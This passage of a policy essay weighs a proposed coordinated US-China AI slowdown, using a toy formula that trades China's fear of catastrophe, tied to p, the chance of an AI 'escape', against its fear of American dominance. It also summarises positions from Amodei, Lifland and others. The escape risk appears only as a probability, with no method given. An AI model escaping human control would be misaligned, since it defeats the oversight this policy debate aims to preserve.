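The effect on the American lead is harder to predict. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China continued at full speed, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between 29 and 83 percent of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese laboratories would gain less from distilling American models if those models improved more slowly.

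Amodei does not want the lead to shrink. His September essay presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up the lead, and in November he backed three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, Mowshowitz reports. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

Under the formula, a delay eases both fears only if the lead also shrinks enough. Suppose Beijing believes that the extra time lowers p, the chance of an escape, from 0.3 to 0.2. Its fear of catastrophe falls from 12 to 8, but its fear of dominance falls below the original 16.8 only if D drops from 60 to less than 52.5. If D drops to 50, fear of dominance falls to 16 and the total falls from 28.8 to 24. If the lead stays the same and D remains at 60, fear of dominance rises to 19.2, though the total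 still falls slightly, to 27.2.

A shrinking lead would in turn alarm Americans who fear Chinese dominance. Leavy (2026) made that objection to Amodei's first essay in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Lifland thinks one country cannot make superintelligence safe alone, because the work may take many years and the American lead is far too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.
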